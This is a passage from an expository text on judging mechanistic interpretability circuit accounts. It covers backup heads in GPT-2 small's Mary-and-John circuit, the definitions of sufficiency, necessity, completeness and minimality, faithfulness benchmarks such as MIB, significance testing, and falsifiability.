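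Of the 81 later units they tested in the four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the line, all with negative slopes, including five that Wang and colleagues had classified as backups. But these five slopes were fairly small. The steepest was about a seventh of the slope for head 10.7, which earlier researchers had found to suppress the model's predicted name.

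The evidence that the response changes gradually is stronger than the evidence that it follows a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. But a curve through the same three points made much smaller errors, and the lines failed beyond a full swap. Nearly all the evidence comes from one task, and the researchers chose the units because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked. This does not contradict the earlier estimate of 30%, because exchanging one natural activation for another does not necessarily shorten the residual stream the way removing a head does.

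These results make it less likely that the backup heads in GPT-2 small are mostly inactive until other components are ablated. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not rule out true backups elsewhere. An account that describes a head as a backup should therefore include predictions of its contribution at several doses of ablation, because a single ablation cannot distinguish a head that becomes active from one that was already active with an opposing effect.

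## Does the account claim that the circuit is sufficient, necessary, complete or minimal?

After choosing an ablation baseline, a researcher still has to decide which parts of the model to overwrite. Overwriting everything outside the circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, while overwriting the circuit itself tests whether it is necessary. A sentence such as "these heads are responsible for the behaviour" could mean either.

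### Four claims in symbols

Wang and colleagues proposed their criteria together with their circuit for the sentences about Mary and John. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. F(C) is that average with every head outside C ablated, and M \ K is the model with the parts in K ablated.

| Claim | In words | In symbols |
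|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The circuit does the task about as well as the model | \|F(M) − F(C)\| is small |
| Necessity | The model does the task badly without the circuit | F(M \ C) is far below F(M) |
| Completeness | The circuit and the model stay alike whatever parts of the circuit a researcher removes from both | \|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)\| is small for every K inside C |
| Minimality | Every part v of the circuit matters in some situation | For every v, some K inside the rest of C makes \|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)\| large |

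Wang and colleagues call sufficiency "faithfulness". Necessity is not one of their three criteria, but completeness nearly implies it. The completeness test removes a set of components K, drawn from the circuit C, from both the circuit and the full model, then compares how the two perform. If K is the whole circuit, the test compares an empty circuit with the model without C. An empty circuit should fail at the task, so if C is complete, the model without C should fail too. If K is empty, the test is the same as the one for faithfulness. Completeness is therefore the strongest of the four claims.

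In a minimal circuit, every part contributes to the task, but a much smaller circuit might still do the task equally well. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest circuit.

### Two logic gates

Suppose a network's output is on if component A or component B is on. Both components start on, and ablating one turns that component off. The network scores 1 if its output is on and 0 otherwise.

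The circuit {A} is sufficient, because A alone keeps the output on. It is not necessary, because B does the same without A. It is not complete either, because removing K = {A} leaves the circuit empty with a score of 0, while the model still has B and scores 1. The circuit {A, B} is complete and minimal, although removing A has no effect while B is present. Once K = {B} is removed, removing A lowers the score from 1 to 0, which is why the definition of minimality allows a researcher to remove other parts first.

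If the output instead requires both A and B, removing either turns it off. Each part is then necessary, and neither is sufficient.

| Circuit | Sufficient | Necessary | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} in "A or B" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| {A, B} in "A or B" | Yes | Only as a pair | Yes | Yes |
| {A} in "A and B" | No | Yes | No | No |
| {A, B} in "A and B" | Yes | Yes, and so is each part | Yes | Yes |

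Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use "complete" in another sense in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They count a circuit as complete if removing it from the model does great damage, which the table above calls necessity. By that standard {A} is complete in "A and B", although it cannot turn the output on on its own. They prefer this test because it takes one ablation instead of a search over every K. Two papers that both report a complete circuit may therefore have tested different things.

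### Clean into corrupted, or corrupted into clean?

Activation patching usually uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) tests whether the clean activations they replace are necessary to maintain it.

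In the two gates, with A and B both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run, the directions give opposite answers:

| Gate | Clean A into the corrupted run | Corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Restores the output | No effect |
| A and B | No effect | Breaks the output |

A search that uses only one direction will therefore miss parts of some circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) demonstrates this on a toy transformer with two heads, x and y, that both output 1. The model computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the result is 1 if either head is on. None of the paper's three search methods found both heads. A method that removes parts one at a time can discard the first head without changing the output, but then has to keep the second. A method based on gradients may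 find neither, because the number inside the ReLU is −1 when both heads are on, so a small change to either head has no effect on the output.

Chen and colleagues recommend searching in both directions and comparing the results. Connections found only when corrupted activations go into the clean run belong to "and" gates, and those found only in the other direction belong to "or" gates. Connections found in both directions belong to what they call adders, where each input contributes its own share. The two searches need equally strict cut-offs. Otherwise some adders will be mistaken for one of the other gates.

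Restoring a component can also recover a behaviour that the component could not perform alone. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the clean run, so all four are necessary. In the corrupted run, restoring the neuron alone is enough to recover "Prize". The neuron could not do the task by itself, but its clean activation already contains the result of what the earlier parts did on the clean prompt.

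"Sufficient" can mean that the circuit does the task when a researcher ablates everything else, or that copying its activations from one run into another transfers the answer. The circuit for Mary and John contains an example of the difference.

### The circuit for Mary and John

The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should choose the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates and 100 first names. They describe a three-step algorithm that would solve the task: find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains.

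They found the circuit by working backwards from the logits. They first looked for heads with a direct effect on the output, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. The 26 heads fall into seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the account |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
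| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and pass on the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name that they attend to |
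| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The evidence is strongest near the output. On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on the right name. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

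The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject, here "John") pass on both the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. To separate the two, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both were different. The resulting logit difference was close to

2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity.

Position is 1 if it matches the original sentence and −1 if it points to the other name. Identity is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. With both reversed, the measured logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so "John" led by almost as much as "Mary" had before. These four heads are therefore sufficient to transfer the answer from one sentence to another, but not to do the task, because other heads have to find the repetition and copy the name.

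The researchers also used the account to predict errors on new inputs. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

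### The backup heads

Since most groups contain several heads that do similar work, Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three known name movers at once and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads' direct effects on the output had grown. The negative name movers also opposed the correct name less, and head 10.7 began to support it.

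The backup group consists of the eight heads with the largest positive effects after this ablation that did not already belong to another group. The researchers used a cut-off of a 2% effect, which they call arbitrary. Four of the heads behave like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. "Backup name mover" therefore describes how these heads affect the output after a particular ablation, and is a poor description of what some of them normally do.

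### How the circuit scored

**Faithfulness.** The circuit's score of 87% means its logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's. The score depends on leaving the MLP layers intact. When the researchers ablated all but the first MLP layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1. The 26 heads are sufficient only in the sense that the model needs few other attention heads.

The researchers also scored a simpler circuit with 13 of the 26 heads, which omitted all the backup and negative heads and some of the duplicate-token and induction heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the full circuit's. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a circuit without half of the helpful heads and all of the harmful ones can match the model's score because the effects of the two omissions cancel. A researcher who cared only about faithfulness would have chosen the smaller circuit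 and not reported the backup heads.

**Completeness.** The definition requires a small gap for every subset K of the circuit's 26 heads, and there are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, such subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore tested only ten random subsets, each group of heads as a whole, and subsets found by a greedy search for large gaps. At each step, the search drew ten of the remaining heads at random and removed the one with the largest effect on the gap.

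The random subsets and the whole groups gave small gaps for the full circuit but large ones for the simpler circuit, so the full circuit looked complete. The greedy search then found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's normal logit difference (the match with the faithfulness score is a coincidence). It found similarly large gaps for both circuits. One of the subsets for the full circuit contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, a combination that no reader of the account would have thought to test.

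Completeness is refuted if removing even one subset leaves the circuit and the model with very different scores, but it isn't established by failing to find such a subset. Random subsets may also be an especially weak test. On average they remove half of the circuit, which probably leaves both the circuit and the model unable to do the task, so their scores are similar. The largest gap found by the greedy search is still only a lower bound on the worst gap.

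To test whether the circuit is minimal, the researchers found, for each of its 26 heads, a set K of other heads such that, once K was removed, removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. Head 7.9 passes easily, since removing it after the three other S-inhibition heads lowered the circuit's logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24. Increases count as well as decreases, so head 10.7 passes because removing it after 11.10 raised the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely pass. Even after the name movers and negative heads were removed, removing either backup lowered the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41.

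So the circuit did well on faithfulness, passed a lenient test of minimality and failed on completeness. The backup heads partly explain why the full circuit did better than the simpler one on random subsets and whole groups. But the greedy search shows that the account leaves out other ways the model can do the task, or other interactions between heads.

### What the usual verbs commit a researcher to

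Most accounts do not use any of these four terms. They contain verbs such as "uses" and "relies on", which a translator has to match to a test:

| Sentence | Most natural claim | Result in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| "These 26 heads are responsible for the behaviour" | Sufficiency, and perhaps completeness | 87% recovered, but completeness fails |
| "The model relies on the name movers" | Necessity | Removing all three costs 5% |
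| "The model uses head 9.0" | Minimality | True, by about 1% after other heads are gone |
| "These are the heads that do the task" | Completeness | The worst gap found is 87% of the normal score |

"Responsible for" is the most ambiguous phrase, and Wang and colleagues use it to define a circuit. It could mean that the circuit can produce the behaviour or that nothing else can.

"Relies on" seems a fair description of the name movers, since they have the largest positive effect on the output in a normal run. But a translator who turned it into a claim that the name movers are necessary would have to reject that claim. The translator could instead state the condition, for example "in the normal run, the name movers contribute most of the direct support for 'Mary'". An ablation that changes what the other heads do would not refute this version, because it is only about the normal run.

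"Uses" is a weaker claim. It could mean that a part contributes when the network runs normally, or only that it would contribute if the network were damaged. Most people would probably say that the "A or B" network uses both inputs, although removing either one alone has no effect.

### Later revisions

Backup heads can be thought of as an "or" gate, as Heimersheim and Nanda suggest. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) measured how well this fits. On one template, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.350. Removing both groups lowered it by 1.869, more than the 0.813 expected if the effects added up. In a pure "or" gate, neither removal would have an effect on its own. The two groups are therefore somewhere between an "or" gate and an adder, and a claim that either group is necessary is partly true.

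The negative name movers interacted with the name movers even more strongly. Across eight types of sentence, removing the negative heads raised the logit difference by 2.270, and removing the name movers lowered it by about 0.304. If the effects were additive, removing both would have raised it by 1.966, but it rose by only 0.136. Erramilli's explanation is that the negative heads have much less to suppress without the name movers. If so, some of the resilience that Wang and colleagues found came from weaker suppression and not from other heads taking over. They had seen the same change in the negative heads, but the name "backup" draws attention to the heads that take over. Interactions between pairs of groups don't explain the whole result, since a further effect of 0.319 appeared only when all three groups were involved.

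Ahmad and colleagues argue that this compensation is already present in the normal model. They also raise doubts about which heads belong in the backup group. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 hardly responded when the researchers changed the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9, although by a second measure all ten later heads responded. Five backups followed their straight-line rule, and one of these, head 11.6, is not among the original eight. They also found that negative head 11.10 responds to the name movers largely through the other negative head, 10.7, a connection missing from the original account.

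To find how few heads can carry the answer in GPT-2 small, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. For each subset, they swapped in activations from the other prompt in the pair and counted how often the answer changed to match. Three heads were enough, but no single head or pair among all 144 was. "Enough" here means that the three heads carry the answer from one run to the other, as the neuron does for "Prize", so the result does not contradict the circuit of 26 heads.

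He and colleagues repeated the test on five more models that differed from the original only in their random seed. In each of these five, a single pair of heads was enough, though all six models chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. The claim that three heads are needed therefore holds only for the original model's weights, even though the other five do the task about equally well.

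## How high must an account score before it is accepted?

Few accounts include a minimum score for acceptance. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the sentences about Mary and John recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, and Redwood Research's preferred account of induction heads scored 86%. Readers had to decide whether either figure was high enough.

### How two errors can average to a perfect score

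Suppose a model has to choose between two answers on each of two prompts. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on the first prompt and 0.4 on the second. A circuit gets them the other way round:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's logit difference | 2.20 | −0.41 | 0.90 |
| Circuit's logit difference | −0.41 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Model's loss | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
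| Circuit's loss | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Divergence between their outputs | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The circuit gives the wrong answer a higher logit where the model gives the right answer a higher logit, and vice versa. It still recovers 100% of the average logit difference and 100% of the loss, because the two errors cancel.

The last row is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full output distributions:

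KL = Σ p(t) ln [p(t) / q(t)].

Here p(t) is the model's probability for token t, q(t) is the circuit's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so an error on one prompt cannot offset an error on another. However, it counts every difference, even noise. It also has no upper limit, so a divergence of 0.65 is hard to judge on its own.

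A researcher can also keep the logit difference but square the gap on each prompt before averaging, which gives 6.8 here instead of zero. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses a measure of this kind.

### A score of 72% that was worse than a constant guess

Redwood Research's bracket classifier shows why a percentage of loss recovered needs a reference point. The classifier has a loss of almost zero, and shuffling the labels raises the loss to 4.30. Since 26% of the strings are balanced, predicting a 26% chance of balance for every string, without looking at it, would give a loss of 0.573, or 87% of the loss recovered.

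| Hypothesis | Loss recovered | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads matter, and each does its stated check | 93% | 0.30 |
| The same, with an account of what heads 1.0 and 2.0 use | 88% | about 0.5 |
| *Constant guess* | *87%* | *0.573* |
| Three heads, with an account of what head 2.1 uses | 84% | about 0.7 |
| Both accounts together | 72% | 1.22 |

By this standard, the full account predicts the labels worse than a constant guess that ignores the string. One of the researchers conceded in a comment that they should probably have reported this comparison. He still considered the result meaningful, because the classifier is extremely confident and scrubbing preserves that confidence. With shuffled labels, 61% of the classifier's answers are still right, so the wrong ones must have an average loss of about 11. The constant guess never has a loss above 1.35, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh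 many right answers.

The accuracy figures support this defence. One version of the account of heads 1.0 and 2.0 had a loss of 0.56, about the same as the constant guess, but it was right on 87% of strings, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The researcher also expected a simple rescaling of the scrubbed network's outputs to do much better than the constant guess, but gave no result for this. One reply was that nobody else should be expected to care about numbers worse than a constant guess without very extensive justification.

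Comparing two scores can be more informative than looking at either alone. When the researchers left the check for an opening bracket out of the hypothesis in the table's first row, its score fell from 93% to 88%. They note that they could not have known from the 88% alone that something was missing.

In another comparison, they tested the claim that these two heads depend on the output of an earlier head, 0.0. The hypothesis scored 88%. When they replaced that output with one from a random string, the score was still 84%. Only the four-point difference is therefore evidence for this part of the account.

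A higher score can be misleading. According to the account, head 2.1 looks for a problem at every position in the string. When the researchers took all of the head's input at a given position from one string, the hypothesis scored 77%. A more specific hypothesis let them take different parts of that input from different strings. This should have been a harder test, but the score rose to 84% because mixing the parts diluted signs of imbalance that the account did not cover. The researchers did not consider the gain legitimate. They suggested letting an adversary require that the parts come from the same string, which the more specific hypothesis also permits. The score would then return to 77%.

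One of the researchers later said that he did not know what such numbers mean. In retrospect, he favoured judging explanations by how much they help with practical tasks. Wang and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they used their account to find sentences that would mislead the model. A test like this needs no percentage scale, but it may use only part of the account, and someone could pass it without using the account at all.

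Neel Nanda worried that the bar is too high, and the bracket classifier gives some support for this. Each half of the account did fairly well, but when the researchers combined the halves, their losses roughly added up. A long account made of approximately correct parts could therefore fail badly and still be useful.

### MIB's two scores

A circuit's score also depends on its size, since a circuit that contains the whole model matches it perfectly. In their benchmark MIB, Mueller and colleagues therefore score a ranking of the model's connections instead of a single circuit. They build ten circuits from the top of the ranking, containing between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, and calculate the faithfulness of each:

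f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)].

N is the full model, ∅ is the model with everything ablated, and m is the logit difference. If k is the share of connections in the circuit, the two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes. It is meant to find the parts that help the model do the task. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and the full model's, which is 1. It is meant to explain everything the model does, including what hurts its performance. A ranking whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If faithfulness were 0 for the smaller half of the sizes and 2 for the larger half, CPR would still be 1, but CMD would rise to 1.

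A random ranking recovers almost nothing until the circuit contains about half of the connections, then rises to 1. This gives a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75. The results that Arad and colleagues report for GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John are far better:

| Method | CMD (0 is best) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP, which estimates each connection's effect from a gradient | 0.03 | 1.20 |
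| EAP-IG, which averages gradients at several points | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| Average of four methods' scores | 0.03 | 2.43 |
| EAP-IG with a better choice of connections | 0.02 | 1.89 |

The two columns cannot describe the same circuits, because if f averages 2.43, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.43. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) explains that the evaluation selects the connections with the highest scores for CPR, but those with the largest absolute scores for CMD. The paper's own method, which corrects the gradient estimates, beat EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of six settings. Because the two measures select circuits differently, a method can do well on both without finding any single circuit that does.

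*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD on related grounds. CMD is meant to reward a method for finding harmful components, but it can penalise the method for doing so. A method that correctly identifies a harmful component ranks it high, so the small circuits include it. Their faithfulness then falls, and CMD gets worse.

Neither score measures whether a ranking is correct. Mueller and colleagues could check this for one model, because they had trained it to implement a known circuit. They measured how often a method ranked a connection from that circuit above one from outside it. The best method did so 81% of the time. Testing every connection exactly had the best CMD on GPT-2 (0.02), but it scored 28% on this test, worse than the random ranking's 44%. They suggest that they may have used too few examples, because this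 method is slow, and that testing connections one at a time misses their combined effects.

### The 2026 leader and its critics

By September 2026, the top method on MIB's official leaderboard had an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which uses gradient descent to learn a ranking of the model's parts. Each training step picks a random circuit size, replaces most of the activity outside the top-ranked parts with activations from another prompt, and adjusts the ranking to increase the logit difference.

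An average of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the model does. This is a success if the aim is to find parts that promote the answer, but it makes the circuits a poor description of the model.

Arora and colleagues themselves identify two flaws in CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some sizes can offset low faithfulness at others. CPR also weights sizes on a linear scale, so circuits with between 0.1% and 1% of the connections account for less than 1% of the score, while those with more than half account for 50%. Their alternative, compactness, uses a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts for a third. It also replaces faithfulness with the share of prompts on which the circuit still prefers the right answer to the alternative, so exceeding the full model's logit difference doesn't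 raise the score. The drawback is that a very slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the leading method's CPR advantage to overshooting, based on tests on MIB's public test set with heads and MLP layers as the units. Over the 12 combinations of model and task, CMD averages 0.92 for the leading method's circuits and 0.24 for their own. Because they developed the rival method and ran it only once per combination, an independent comparison would be welcome. They also report that the leading method beat theirs on a score that caps faithfulness at 1 and gives more weight to small circuits, because its faithfulness rose earlier.

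The choice of summary can reverse a ranking even without a large overshoot. In one of their examples, one method recovers the behaviour with very small circuits, while another recovers nothing until it has about 1% of the parts and then overshoots:

| Summary | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Capped score with more weight on small circuits | 0.76 | 0.59 |

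Vaidyanathan and colleagues also check whether a circuit is specific to its task. They ablate it, measure the damage to that task, and subtract the average damage to other tasks. For four of five tasks in the model Qwen3-1.7B, ablating the circuit found with one version of EAP-IG damaged the target task as much as ablating the circuits found with the best methods. For three of the five, however, it damaged the other tasks more than the target. Those circuits evidently include parts that many tasks depend on, so a high necessity score is weak evidence that a circuit explains one task in particular.

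### Null hypotheses instead of percentages

A hypothesis test replaces the question of how high a score should be with the question of whether a result could be due to chance. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes three strict tests, each with a null hypothesis that the researchers try to reject:

- Equivalence: the circuit is about as likely to beat the full model on a random input as to lose to it. The tolerance is 0.1, so the chance of winning may be between 40% and 60%.
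- Independence: after the circuit is ablated, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing a given connection changes the circuit's performance more than removing an irrelevant one does, at least 90% of the time.

To get irrelevant connections for the last test, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, assume that the path does nothing, and then remove one of its connections. They test at the 5% level and correct for the number of connections tested.

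They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two belong to tiny transformers compiled from programs, so the right circuit is known, and these fitted the criteria well. The other four came from trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, in a small model | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Python function descriptions, in a small model | Fails | Fails | Passes |
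| Mary and John, in GPT-2 small | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Greater-than comparisons, in GPT-2 small | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Both circuits fell well short of minimality. The researchers could remove about 20% of the connections from the circuit for Mary and John, and about half of those from the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

The circuits did much better when compared with random circuits. Those for Mary and John and for greater-than comparisons were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. The other two beat random circuits containing 30% of the model. This rules out luck as the reason for their scores, but a circuit can be far better than random and still be a poor explanation.

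In a similar comparison for necessity, ablating each circuit did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. But for the two circuits in GPT-2, ablating the circuit also did more damage than ablating the whole model when the replacement activations came from a matched prompt, though not when they were zeros. The researchers concluded that ablation damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

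A circuit passes the strict tests when the researchers fail to reject the null hypothesis, which is weaker than showing that the hypothesis is true. With little data, almost any circuit would pass. The researchers acknowledge that they did not study how often a bad circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests.

The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. The circuit in the two-prompt example does better than the model on one prompt and worse on the other, so it would pass on many prompts like these. A circuit that always did very slightly worse than the model would fail. Whether the test is too strict depends on what the account is for. An engineer who wants to predict the model's answers would prefer the circuit that is always slightly worse.

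### How much a score depends on the sample

A significance test takes the circuit as given, but the circuit is itself the result of calculations on a sample of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) writes this as

C = A({Ŝ(e)}, Λ).

Ŝ(e) is the estimated importance of component e, averaged over the sample. Λ stands for settings such as the cut-off, and A is the procedure that selects the circuit. A different sample changes the estimates, and a small change can add or remove a component whose estimate is near the cut-off. According to the paper, researchers seldom report how uncertain or stable their circuits are.

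Even the sign of a connection's score can be uncertain. Arad and colleagues describe work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that EAP-IG can give the same connection a positive score on one sample and a negative score on another. Whether an account describes the connection as helping with the task or interfering with it would then depend on the sample. To address this, the researchers drew repeated samples from the training data, recalculated the scores for each, and discarded connections whose sign was inconsistent. This filter was part of the method in the last row of the GPT-2 table. It did not help everywhere. For Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions, the method had a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

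Small test sets also make scores uncertain. MIB's private test set has 1,000 sentences about Mary and John but only 50 multiple-choice questions. If a circuit preserved the right answer on 80% of those 50 questions, the standard error would be almost 6 percentage points, so a lead of two or three points would be weak evidence that one circuit is better than another.

Methods that learn a ranking can also produce a different one on each run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues retrained their main configurations between 5 and 35 times per task. They added runs when the first five showed no clear difference from the baseline, and they acknowledge that a clear result is weaker evidence in those cases. A researcher who keeps collecting data until a difference appears will sometimes find one by chance.

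### The worst input and the guaranteed minimum

An account can have a precisely measured average score and still fail completely on some inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looks for such inputs by measuring the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's on each input and examining the largest values. It tests three circuits, for Mary and John, greater-than comparisons and Python function descriptions. The first and third behaved very differently from the model on some ordinary inputs from their own tasks.

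A worst-case pass mark requires that the circuit never differ from the model by more than a stated amount. It is easier to interpret than a pass mark for the average, but much harder to meet, and cases outside the sample may show larger differences.

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, remove that last doubt by proving a lower bound on a model's accuracy. They studied small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. Running the model on every possible input would prove its exact accuracy, but this takes a great deal of computation and requires no understanding of the mechanism. With a correct account of the mechanism, one can treat many inputs together, which shortens the proof. Wherever the account leaves something out, one has to assume the worst case, which lowers the bound.

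An account gets two scores, the length of the proof and the accuracy the proof guarantees. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts gave better bounds on accuracy.

The main obstacle was that small errors added up and had no structure that a proof could use. Suppose the terms included in an account give the right answer's logit a lead of 5, but the account leaves out ten small terms that could each reduce the lead by up to 0.6. In practice the omitted terms would mostly cancel, and the account would score well on any averaged measure. But the proof has to allow for a total reduction of 6, so it cannot guarantee that the model gives the right answer.

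## How do vague accounts escape refutation?

No experiment tests a circuit account on its own. To predict the result of an intervention, a researcher has to combine the account with assumptions about the inputs, the mapping, the ablation baseline and the pass mark. If the prediction fails, the account or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the result does not show which. Pierre Duhem made this point about physics experiments in 1906. A researcher whose prediction fails can therefore always blame an assumption instead of the account, sometimes correctly. For example, when the accuracy of a circuit for recalling players' sports fell to 0%, this was partly because the replacement activations pushed the model towards a wrong sport.

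An account compatible with every possible result does not even need this defence. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a scientific theory has to rule something out. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply his criterion to mechanistic interpretability. They count an explanation as valid only if it yields testable predictions, and their grading scheme has no middle grade for this requirement.

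Vagueness is a matter of degree, though, and they measure it separately, as a lack of precision:

Precision(H) = 𝔼[ln P(x | H)].

P(x | H) is the probability that explanation H gives to result x, and the average is over the results expected if H is true. In an invented example, the possible effects of an ablation, from 0% to 100%, are divided into ten equal ranges. The account "this head helps" might give each range a probability of 0.1. A sharper account gives 0.9 to the range from 60% to 70% and shares the other 0.1 equally among the remaining nine. Their precisions are −2.30 and −0.54. A result of 65% is nine times as probable under the sharper account as under the vague one, while a result of 20% is nine times as probable under the vague account. No result is especially improbable under the vague account, but a result that fits it is also weak evidence for it.

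### What a researcher can say after a failed test

Circuit accounts leave room for at least five replies to an unwelcome result:

| What the account left open | Possible reply | What would have ruled it out |
|---|---|---|
| How strong the effect is ("helps", "is involved in") | "There is some effect, so the head does help" | A minimum effect and its direction |
| Which inputs it covers | "The account was never about this kind of text" | A rule for generating or selecting inputs |
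| Which components it includes | "Another head belongs to the circuit too" | A fixed list, with new inputs for any revised list |
| Whether other parts can compensate | "A backup took over" | Named backups and their predicted responses |
| What counts as success | "60% is high for a model of this size" | A pass mark and a failing score |

The claim that a head "helps" with a task is almost impossible to refute, because overwriting nearly any head changes the output slightly. If the direction of that change were a matter of chance, about half of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would help. The claim that a head "is involved in" a task doesn't specify a direction, so it is true even of the negative name movers in the circuit for Mary and John, which lower the right name's logit.

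Adding components after a failure is harder to judge, since researchers should correct an incomplete account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. In their version, no small edit to such an explanation increases its log accuracy minus its complexity. If complexity is measured in bits, specifying one of 144 heads takes about 7.2 bits, so an extra head is worth adding only if it makes the observed results more than 144 times as probable.

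Few circuit accounts assign probabilities to results, so nobody can do this calculation for them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that the field has no agreed measure of simplicity. Fruitfulness, another of the virtues they discuss, is easier to apply. It measures how well an explanation predicts data that were unavailable when someone wrote it. A researcher who adds a head to a circuit after a failed test can check whether the larger circuit does better on new sentences.

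### When an appeal to backups is legitimate

Self-repair occurs in language models, so a researcher may reasonably suspect it when an ablation has little effect. But "another part took over" also fits the result of ablating a head that never did anything. Invoking self-repair is legitimate if it leads to a new prediction that the researcher then tests.

In the circuit for Mary and John, removing the three name movers did little harm, which Wang and colleagues attributed to backup heads. If that is right, removing the name movers and the backups together should do more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each group alone. Erramilli later found that the joint removal did more than twice as much harm as that sum. This result supports the backup explanation, which the test could have refuted. If the name movers had been unimportant all along, removing both groups would have done little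 more harm than removing the backups alone.

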